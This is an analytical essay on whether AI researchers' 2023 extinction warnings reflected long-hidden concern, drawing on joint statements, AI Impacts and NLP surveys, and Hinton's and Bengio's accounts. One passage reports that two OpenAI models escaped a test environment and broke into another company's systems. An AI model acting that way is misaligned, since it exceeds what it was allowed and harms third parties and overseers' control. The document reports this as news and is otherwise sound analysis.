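In the preamble to the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They wanted to overcome this obstacle and create common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures" who "also" took those risks seriously. The word "also" suggests that they were addressing readers who were already worried and might think they were alone. The word "growing" suggests that some experts had become worried recently, so the preamble is compatible with both long-held concern and recent changes of mind. The organisers were campaigners, not neutral witnesses to how hard it was to speak, but their wording shows what problem they thought they were solving.

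The organizers recruited signatories in an order that suited the purpose. Roose reported that they first shared the text with a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. When the statement was published on 30 May 2023, it had more than 350 signatures. An engineer who might have signed only after dozens of others had done so never had to be publicly listed among the first few names. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which mattered because a few forged names would have given critics a reason to doubt the rest.

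The list included people from well beyond the AI laboratories:

- the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with other executives from those companies and from Microsoft;
- researchers behind famous systems, such as David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on every version of GPT up to then;
- professors of computer science, including some at Chinese universities;
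- scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and philosophers, lawyers and economists;
- public figures such as Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia.

The website labels each person either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", so readers can separate expert opinion from general support. It lists Hassabis and Amodei as scientists and Altman as a notable figure. The environmentalist Bill McKibben said in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. People such as McKibben had little to fear from reviewers of machine-learning papers. Their names made the list look broader, but a worried researcher could learn how her own colleagues might react only from the names of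 people in her field.

### What twenty-two words leave out

The statement is 22 words long and proposes no remedy. Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would dilute the message. According to Meyer, he also thought that with longer texts "people might object to small details". For example, if a statement contained five proposals, and each independently put off one in five potential signers, only about a third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) would accept the whole text.

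Because the statement is only one sentence long, a signature does not show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in two would sign the same sentence as someone who puts it at one in a thousand, who can reasonably sign because even that chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million. A signature also does not show when the signer expects the danger or what she would give up to avoid it. Meyer thought the lack of detail had probably attracted Altman and Amodei, because it left the companies' options open. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The one-sentence statement has even less nuance, as Meyer pointed out, but it does not mention a pause.

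Readers also could not tell what proportion of the field was concerned. The Saudi men saw how many of a known group agreed, whereas readers of the statement saw only who had signed. The list was good evidence against the belief that there were only "a handful of doomers", which Hendrycks had called a common misconception. But 350 people could have signed whether a small minority of the profession was worried or most of it was.

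### What the signatories of other letters asked for

AI researchers signed joint statements before 2023 and have signed several since. How much a company employee risked by signing depended on what the statement asked her employer to do.

| Date | Statement | What the signatories asked for | What it would have required of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | More research on making AI reliable and useful | Nothing it was not glad to support |
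| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Respect for 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risks | Good intentions, with no means of enforcement |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Stopping its most important work |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | A global effort to reduce the risk of extinction | Nothing specific |
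| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Giving up what several companies call their goal |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for tools that could slow AI development | Nothing at once, though perhaps limits later |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the 2015 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute while they were playing down the danger. Few researchers would refuse to endorse better research, so their signatures revealed almost nothing about what they feared. Krueger, who was already alarmed, found the mild language inadequate, and in his first message to Bengio's mailing list he complained that the institute's research priorities lacked urgency.

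The 2017 principles came out of the institute's conference at Asilomar in California, and each had the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, they included a call for teams to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another was to plan against "catastrophic or existential risks". Bengio and Hassabis were among those who endorsed the list. Prominent researchers could therefore endorse a mention of existential risk six years before the 2023 wave, at least when it was one of 23 principles. The taboo that Krueger described may have applied less to mentioning existential risk than to making it one's main subject.

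The pause letter was harder for company employees to sign. It asked laboratories to stop training their next models and, in a passage reproduced by Longterm Wiki, said that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". An OpenAI engineer who signed would have been telling her chief executive to stop work and give up some of his authority. Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories signed. Not signing does not show a lack of concern, since some, like Hinton, thought a pause unrealistic, and others may have agreed with the worry but not the remedy.

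Two months later, executives who had rejected a voluntary pause signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. "Extinction" is a more frightening word than "pause", so they seem to have objected less to sounding alarmed than to committing their companies to something. The statement made it easier to express a belief about AI risk, but it was still about as hard to demand that one's own company change course.

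The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its organisers again wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to build it. In their own polling, 64 per cent of respondents agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe, and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the one in May 2023, did not. The two statements may have been about equally easy for a professor to sign, but a chief executive who signed the second would have been calling for a ban on his own project.

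### Employees who sign while still employed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI systems might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

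*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on GitHub that day, contains 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them were Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dragan and Dawn Song, who was a vice-president at Meta by 2026, had both signed the extinction statement as Berkeley professors, and both continued to speak out after moving to companies.

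The signatories were trying to solve a different coordination problem from the one a worried researcher faced in 2023. An AI company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but could lose its position by doing so alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, and in both China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. The companies and governments are in the same position as Chwe's marchers.

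Employees of Google and OpenAI had used a similar argument in a letter urging limits on military AI. At the time, their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the US Department of War that Anthropic had rejected. The employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

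The July statement's wording was a compromise, like that of the extinction statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi praised the organisers for saying as much as they could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in a critique Zvi quotes that they had softened their description of the danger. He argued that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of systems that escape a test environment, while signatories could privately take it to mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was the right choice.

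Seventy signatories left public comments, which show how much people who sign the same text can disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want "an indefinite ban", and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Such comments restore some of the information that a short text leaves out, although the people who write them are probably not typical of the other signatories.

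News coverage could raise the cost of signing a joint statement by misreporting what it asks for. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes a demand that the employees' statement does not contain. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Most people learn about a joint statement from the news, so the headline may become common knowledge. A cautious employee therefore has to consider how the statement might be reported, as well as what it says, before she signs.

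### When the employer agrees

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In a post quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". Anthropic pointed to its research on AI systems that improve themselves. Gold reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

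An employer's endorsement makes signing a statement safer, since a company is unlikely to punish people for agreeing with it, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence that the signer is worried. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees are worried. If signing is risky, perhaps 10 of the worried employees sign and none of the others do, so every signer is worried. If the chief executive signs first, 30 of the worried employees might sign, along with 15 colleagues who want to seem loyal or see no harm in signing. The list would be more than four times as long, but a third of the signers would not be worried.

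The numbers are compatible with such an effect. Zvi quotes estimates by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic was the company whose chief executive, Amodei, signed. But it also attracts people who worry about AI, so its lead might have been just as large if he had not signed.

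More than 1,100 people had signed the statement when it came out, and the companies endorsed it publicly only in response, so their endorsements cannot explain most of the signatures. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later, about 17 per cent more than akrolsmir's count. Employees may have known what their leaders thought before the public did. On the day the statement appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that society might need time to adjust to what the new systems could do.

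A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reported widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories. By the time of the July statement, people therefore had both more reason to worry and more people to speak alongside. As with the warnings of 2023, it is hard to tell which led them to speak.

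Even with this support, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. On the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, four of the five serving employees had withheld theirs. The lower share suggests that signing had become less frightening, but the later statement also placed much weaker demands on companies and made no accusations against them. The list includes each anonymous signatory's employer, so anyone could check whether people at Google and Meta hid their names more often than people at the two companies that endorsed the text. If they did not, fear of the employer was probably not the main reason. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists, hostile strangers online, or the charge that such letters serve to protect established companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treated that charge as unproven.

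A few signatories added comments that went further than their employers had. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks "much more likely". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, made a milder comment and said she was signing in a personal capacity. Once a thousand colleagues have signed, a critical comment attracts less attention than it would alone, and a manager who objected to it would have to explain why they accepted the signature but not the comment.

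Jacob Coxon also signed under his own name while working at Anthropic. The statement left out some of what he wanted to say about the companies, and six weeks later he resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives.

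## What researchers said when their answers were anonymous

People who sign an open letter, even anonymously, have chosen to join a public debate. Confidential surveys also reach researchers who would never sign anything. If colleagues and employers cannot see the answers, respondents have little reason to sound calmer than they are, so their answers should be close to their private views. Surveys from before 2023 are the most useful because Hinton and Bengio had not yet spoken out.

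AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The answers are confidential but not strictly anonymous, since Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. Respondents might therefore care what Grace thinks of them, but they do not have to worry about their own departments.

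### Four rounds of one survey

Grace and her colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because of this assumption, researchers who expected such machines in ten years could give the same answer as those who expected them in two hundred.

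The median probability researchers gave to the worst outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the second figure on 4 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts had contacted researchers who had published papers at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17 per cent, responded.

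A median of 5 per cent means that the researcher in the middle of the range gave an extremely bad outcome a one-in-twenty chance, not that one researcher in twenty expected it. Opinions in 2022 varied widely. Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while 25 per cent gave it no chance.

"Extremely bad" might include disasters well short of extinction, so Grace added two questions in 2022. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median was 5 per cent. The other asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to the same result, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that result.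 But different people answered the two questions, and Grace pointed out that the median lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent, so a few answers could move it from one to the other.

AI Impacts ran the third round in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. It contacted about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, up from two, and 15 per cent took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the results, reports 2,778 respondents and calls the survey the largest of its kind. The medians for the three existing questions were still 5, 5 and 10 per cent. A new version of the extinction question, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5 per cent.

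AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. Ten per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10 per cent.

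| Answers collected | Median for an "extremely bad" outcome | Median for extinction or similar disempowerment | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 5% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | – | 10% | 2042 |

### Before, during and after the 2023 wave

The median did not change between 2016 and 2022, but a minority became much more pessimistic. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 per cent chance rose from 3 to 9 per cent. In 2022, respondents on average gave an extremely bad outcome a 14 per cent chance and a bad one another 17 per cent.

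If 9 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 were very worried, that would be 1,800 people, about five times as many as had signed the extinction statement when it appeared. At the 2016 rate of 3 per cent, it would be 600. These estimates are loose, because the earlier surveys covered a narrower group and worried people may have been more willing to answer. But they suggest that an organiser could have found several hundred alarmed AI researchers before GPT-4 existed, without having to persuade anyone.

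Three times as many respondents held the most pessimistic view in 2022 as in 2016, which is also evidence that researchers' beliefs changed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 cannot explain this change, because both were released after the 2022 survey. Some of the researchers who spoke in 2023 may therefore have changed their minds years earlier without telling anyone.

The comparison between the 2022 and October 2023 rounds is the most relevant to the 2023 wave of warnings, which came between them. If the new systems had persuaded most researchers that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, the median answer should have risen, but it did not. This favours the explanation that researchers were already concerned and now had less to lose by saying so.

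However, researchers did change their minds about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving moved from 2059 to 2047, the largest shift in the series. To use invented numbers, if a researcher in both years gives such machines, once built, a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but her estimate of the chance that they arrive within twenty years rises from 20 to 40 per cent, her answer to the extinction question stays the same. Yet the chance of a catastrophe caused by machines that arrive in those twenty years doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, which gives her good reason to be more worried and to say so. Bengio's old argument that human-level AI was decades or centuries away was also about timing. A stable answer to the extinction question is therefore weaker evidence that researchers' beliefs stayed the same than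 it first appears.

A median can also hide large changes in individual opinion. If 40 researchers give 1 per cent, 21 give 5 per cent and 40 give 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. If a new AI system then frightens the 40 who gave 10 per cent into raising their answers to 50 per cent, the median is still 5 per cent. The median would also stay the same if equal numbers of researchers crossed it in opposite directions.

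Different people answered in each round. The 2024 invitations went to people who had published in 2023, some of whom may not have been in the field in 2016. The median could have stayed stable while established researchers became more worried and calmer newcomers joined, or the reverse. Expanding from two publication venues to six could also have hidden a change in views, although AI Impacts reports that the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show how many had changed their minds.

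The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the underlying change may have been small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the general extinction question in 2023 as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 respondents. Portfolio gives the 2024 mean as 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median had only just crossed the divide that Grace noticed in 2022. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5 per cent and 49 answer 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent, and it doubles if two researchers move from 5 to 10.

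This rise in concern, whatever its size, came after the warnings, so it cannot have caused them. Researchers may have been reacting to the AI systems of 2024, or Hinton and Bengio may have persuaded some of them. According to the survey report, employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The results therefore can't be used to test Jacob Coxon's claim about the private fears of his former colleagues.

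The news site Cybernews ran a more recent, much smaller poll. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of 103 AI researchers surveyed in early October 2026, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. The poll took place a month after Coxon's resignation had put the subject in the news, and nobody asked the same question before 2023.

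### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Hendrycks claimed that AI researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. Testing a claim like this requires asking people what they believe and what they think others believe. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked both questions of researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

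The analysis covered only the 327 respondents who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of all the researchers who met that criterion. Thirty-six per cent of them thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Among women, 46 per cent thought so.

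People with very different levels of fear could agree, because "plausible" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online post about the results, some imagined an AI system failing in unfamiliar conditions and setting off a weapons launch, which would not require AI smarter than people. Others disagreed only because nuclear war seemed too extreme a comparison, so more than 36 per cent may have been seriously worried about some kind of harm.

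In the same survey, 87 per cent thought that their field would do good in the future, and 23 per cent of all respondents both agreed with this and thought catastrophe was possible. A researcher who kept building language models in 2022 might therefore have thought the benefits were worth the danger, and was not necessarily unworried or hiding anything.

Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40 per cent. Some guesses were badly wrong. On average, they expected 47 per cent to agree that simply scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also underestimated the share who thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, by 19 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggested that people who held this view might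 be reluctant to voice it publicly.

Respondents were much better at guessing their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the broad abilities of a person. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57 per cent thought that recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents correctly expected both questions to divide the field. NLP researchers as a group therefore already knew, six months before ChatGPT, that many of their colleagues took AGI seriously. This counts against strong pluralistic ignorance, at least about whether the subject deserved attention.

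Hendrycks, however, was talking about fear of a catastrophe. Michael and colleagues named only two statements as noticeably more controversial than respondents had expected, both about whether language technology would need knowledge built in by experts. The statement about catastrophe was not one of them. If respondents had expected only 15 per cent to agree with it, when 36 per cent did, it should have been on that list. So they probably did not greatly underestimate this concern either.

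Individuals could guess badly even when the average guess was accurate. On government regulation, the average guess was close to the 41 per cent who supported it, but 31 per cent of respondents thought that fewer than one in five of their colleagues did. A worried researcher could therefore have believed that she was almost alone even if the average guess was right. People who don't know the answer also tend to guess near the middle, which would make their guesses look accurate for any statement that about half the field agreed with.

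The sample was probably more aware of public arguments than the field as a whole, since 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues also warned that the answers might lie somewhere between belief and signalling. Someone who dislikes the people she associates with AGI may disagree with a statement because it sounds like them, even when her answer is confidential and she has no reason to fear other people's reactions.

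### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually concerned about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

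*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was between 40 and 60 per cent. Interest in the subject probably explains part of why this was higher than the median among AI Impacts' respondents, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

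AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could find and offering payment. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question that year, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 per cent said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample can have included. The median estimate was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little.

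A rough calculation suggests that deliberate refusals may not have changed the 2023 median answer of 5 per cent. From a tiny informal poll, Grace guessed that about 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, which in 2023 would have been about 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered "zero" and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the responses received. By AI Impacts' own figures, that answer was still 5 per cent. The guess is weak, because only twelve people had explained why they declined, and two of them gave reasons of this kind. They expected such research to encourage campaigns for slower AI progress, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

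Some known differences in who responds would lower the reported risk. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to take part in 2023, and those who did gave higher chances of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These people are not necessarily less worried about the consequences, and researchers who expect powerful machines soon may be more afraid of them.

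Other critics say that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, Scientific American reported. Someone who has never considered a danger may assume it is real because an expert is asking about it. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents in 2023 answered a question about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, and that several versions of the extinction question produced similar answers.

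Wording affects other answers in the series. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098. The two definitions differ somewhat, but the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Because answers are so sensitive to wording, the 5 per cent figure is not a precise measurement.

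Respondents may also have written "5 per cent" when they meant a far smaller chance. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than the usual ones. Grace replied that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would more likely round it to 0 or 1 per cent than to 5. She also noted that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, though more thought should have lowered their answers if the usual figures were just careless.

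Her reply is reasonable, but it cannot show that a hurried answer reflects a considered opinion. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects. According to Grace's 2022 post, Zhang and colleagues got an answer of 2 per cent to a similar question. The difference between 2 and 5 per cent may be due more to the questions and samples than to researchers' fears.

The change from year to year matters more than the exact level for deciding between the explanations of the 2023 wave. AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical, so if a question doubled people's apparent worry in 2022, it should have done the same in 2023. The comparison would fail only if the bias had changed, which could have happened because extinction was a familiar topic by October 2023 and a researcher could have been repeating a number from the news.

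### Whether a 5 per cent answer was a hidden concern

AI Impacts found the same 5 per cent median among people who had given the subject little or very little thought. This is the best evidence that committed safety researchers did not create the median, but it also makes the median poor evidence of hidden concern. The questionnaire illustrated "very little" with the words "I can't remember thinking about this". A researcher who chose that answer and then gave extinction a 5 per cent chance had not been hiding a fear from her colleagues, and she may not have had an opinion until Grace asked for one. Her answer fits Krueger's impression that nobody in the field was really thinking about the problem. It would also fit motivated avoidance if she had turned away from the subject whenever it came up.

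Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This does not contradict the AI Impacts results, since a person can believe in a small chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos. In December 2024, 83 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. They were also divided on whether AI should slow down, with 34 per cent saying a faster pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years and 34 per cent preferring a slower one.

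Even so, a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone is very large, and a researcher who believed the number she gave could have signed the extinction statement honestly. The survey question closest to the statement's wording was whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. The share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" was 49 per cent in 2016, 69 per cent in 2022 and 72 per cent in December 2024. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, and by the summer of 2022 a large majority already favoured something close to what the signatories asked for the following spring. However, "safety research" can refer to fairly ordinary failures as well as to extinction, so some of that majority might not have signed.

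Researchers could already have learned that their colleagues had such opinions, because AI Impacts published the 2022 results nine months before the extinction statement. Its first survey was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. If worried researchers had kept quiet only because each thought the others were calm, publication might have been enough to start them talking. But the first paper's abstract covered only when machines would reach various abilities, not extinction, so many people who discussed the paper may never have noticed the 5 per cent. The answers were also anonymous, so the results did not identify any colleagues whom a nervous researcher could join in speaking publicly.

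Hidden concern is most plausible among the 9 per cent who, in 2022, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 per cent or more, since they can hardly have thought the question trivial. If the sample was representative, about one in eleven people at a large machine-learning conference held that view, yet Krueger remembers mostly polite indifference at such events. Some of the 9 per cent may have talked openly about their fears, and others may have expected the machines to arrive so late that they saw no reason to raise the alarm. The surveys show roughly how many researchers were seriously worried, but not how many of them kept silent, or why.

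## What individual researchers say about their own change

The AI Impacts surveys cannot show how any one researcher's opinion changed, so we have to rely on what researchers say about themselves. Hinton and Bengio have both described their change of mind at length. Both had talked to interviewers about the same dangers years before, so we can check their memories against those older remarks. In each case, what changed might have been the person's beliefs, their willingness to think about the dangers, or what they stood to lose by saying what they believed.

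### Hinton in 2015 and 2023

When he left Google, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or longer, and that he no longer thought so. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his new, tentative estimate as 5 to 20 years.

Hinton remembered his old estimate correctly. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) reports that after his keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

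Hinton was already uneasy, however. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained that people either thought controlling AI was hopeless or assumed the problem would solve itself, and that both views excused doing nothing. Hinton placed himself in the first group and said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he did the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the magazine's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

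So Hinton had considered the danger long before 2023 and spoke openly about it to a reporter while he worked for Google, but he did not see it as urgent. Krueger remembers him playing the danger down in those years. Both accounts may be right, because a scientist who expects a problem in 2070 can admit it in conversation and still tell students that they have nothing to worry about.

Accounts differ on exactly when Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI risk, but none suggests that he kept his concern private for long. The *New York Times* dated the change to 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building systems with much more data. Time (2023) reported a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023. The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, from an interview on the day his departure from Google became public, says that he had been unable to sleep for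 months. If the February date is right, he told a television interviewer within weeks that AI might conceivably wipe out humanity. If he changed his mind in 2022, he may have kept a growing worry to himself for about a year, perhaps partly because of his job.

### Why copies of a program learn faster than people

In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said that he changed his mind when he realised that digital intelligence had an advantage over biological intelligence. He credited ChatGPT with changing the general public's minds, but not his own. According to Time, he had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he built, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. In 2023 he began to suspect that the machines already learned in a better way than the brain.

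His argument starts from where a neural network keeps its knowledge, which is in the strengths of its connections. In a digital computer these strengths are numbers, and any machine that runs the same program can use the same numbers. An operator can therefore run many identical copies of a network, give each one different data, and let each work out how its connections ought to change. If $w$ stands for the old strengths and $\Delta_i$ for the change that copy $i$ works out, all $k$ copies can then adopt

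$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i .$$

Every copy of the model now benefits from data it never saw. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) imagined thousands of agents learning from thousands of datasets this way.

People cannot copy their knowledge directly to one another. Hinton compares the brain to an analog computer whose learning uses the quirks of its own hardware. One brain's connection strengths would therefore be useless in another, and they are lost when the person dies. A younger person can acquire the knowledge only by imitating what an older one produces, which Hinton calls education and describes as slow and painful.

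Bengio, who took up the argument, puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to read aloud at that rate. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a student can learn quantum mechanics without copying every connection in the teacher's brain. Hinton claims in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* that digital networks are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He also told the conference that Brown covered that large language models had far fewer connections than a person but knew perhaps a thousand times as much, which would mean they stored more knowledge in each connection.

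Engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade by then, but large language models gave Hinton a reason to think that the technique mattered more than he had supposed. Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, recalls an "ebullient advocate" of an unfashionable research programme. Wright suggests that the power of today's models was implicit in that programme, but so vaguely that nobody grasped it until much later.

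The argument about copies shows why a system that reached human level might soon pass it, but not that a machine would want to harm anyone. Hinton became alarmed because he already doubted that people could control something cleverer than themselves. He reports that LeCun expects people to build obedient machines and stay in charge of them. This difference may explain why the three laureates disagreed about the danger even though they agreed that human-level AI was plausible within a couple of decades.

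### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio's earlier opinion was much calmer than Hinton's. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Ford (2018) asked him whether people should worry about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. "I'm not concerned about these things," Bengio answered. He thought the scenarios were incompatible with the way researchers built AI, called them science fiction, and suspected they drew attention away from killer robots and biased data. But he allowed that things might be different in a few decades, and he thought it fine that some people studied the question.

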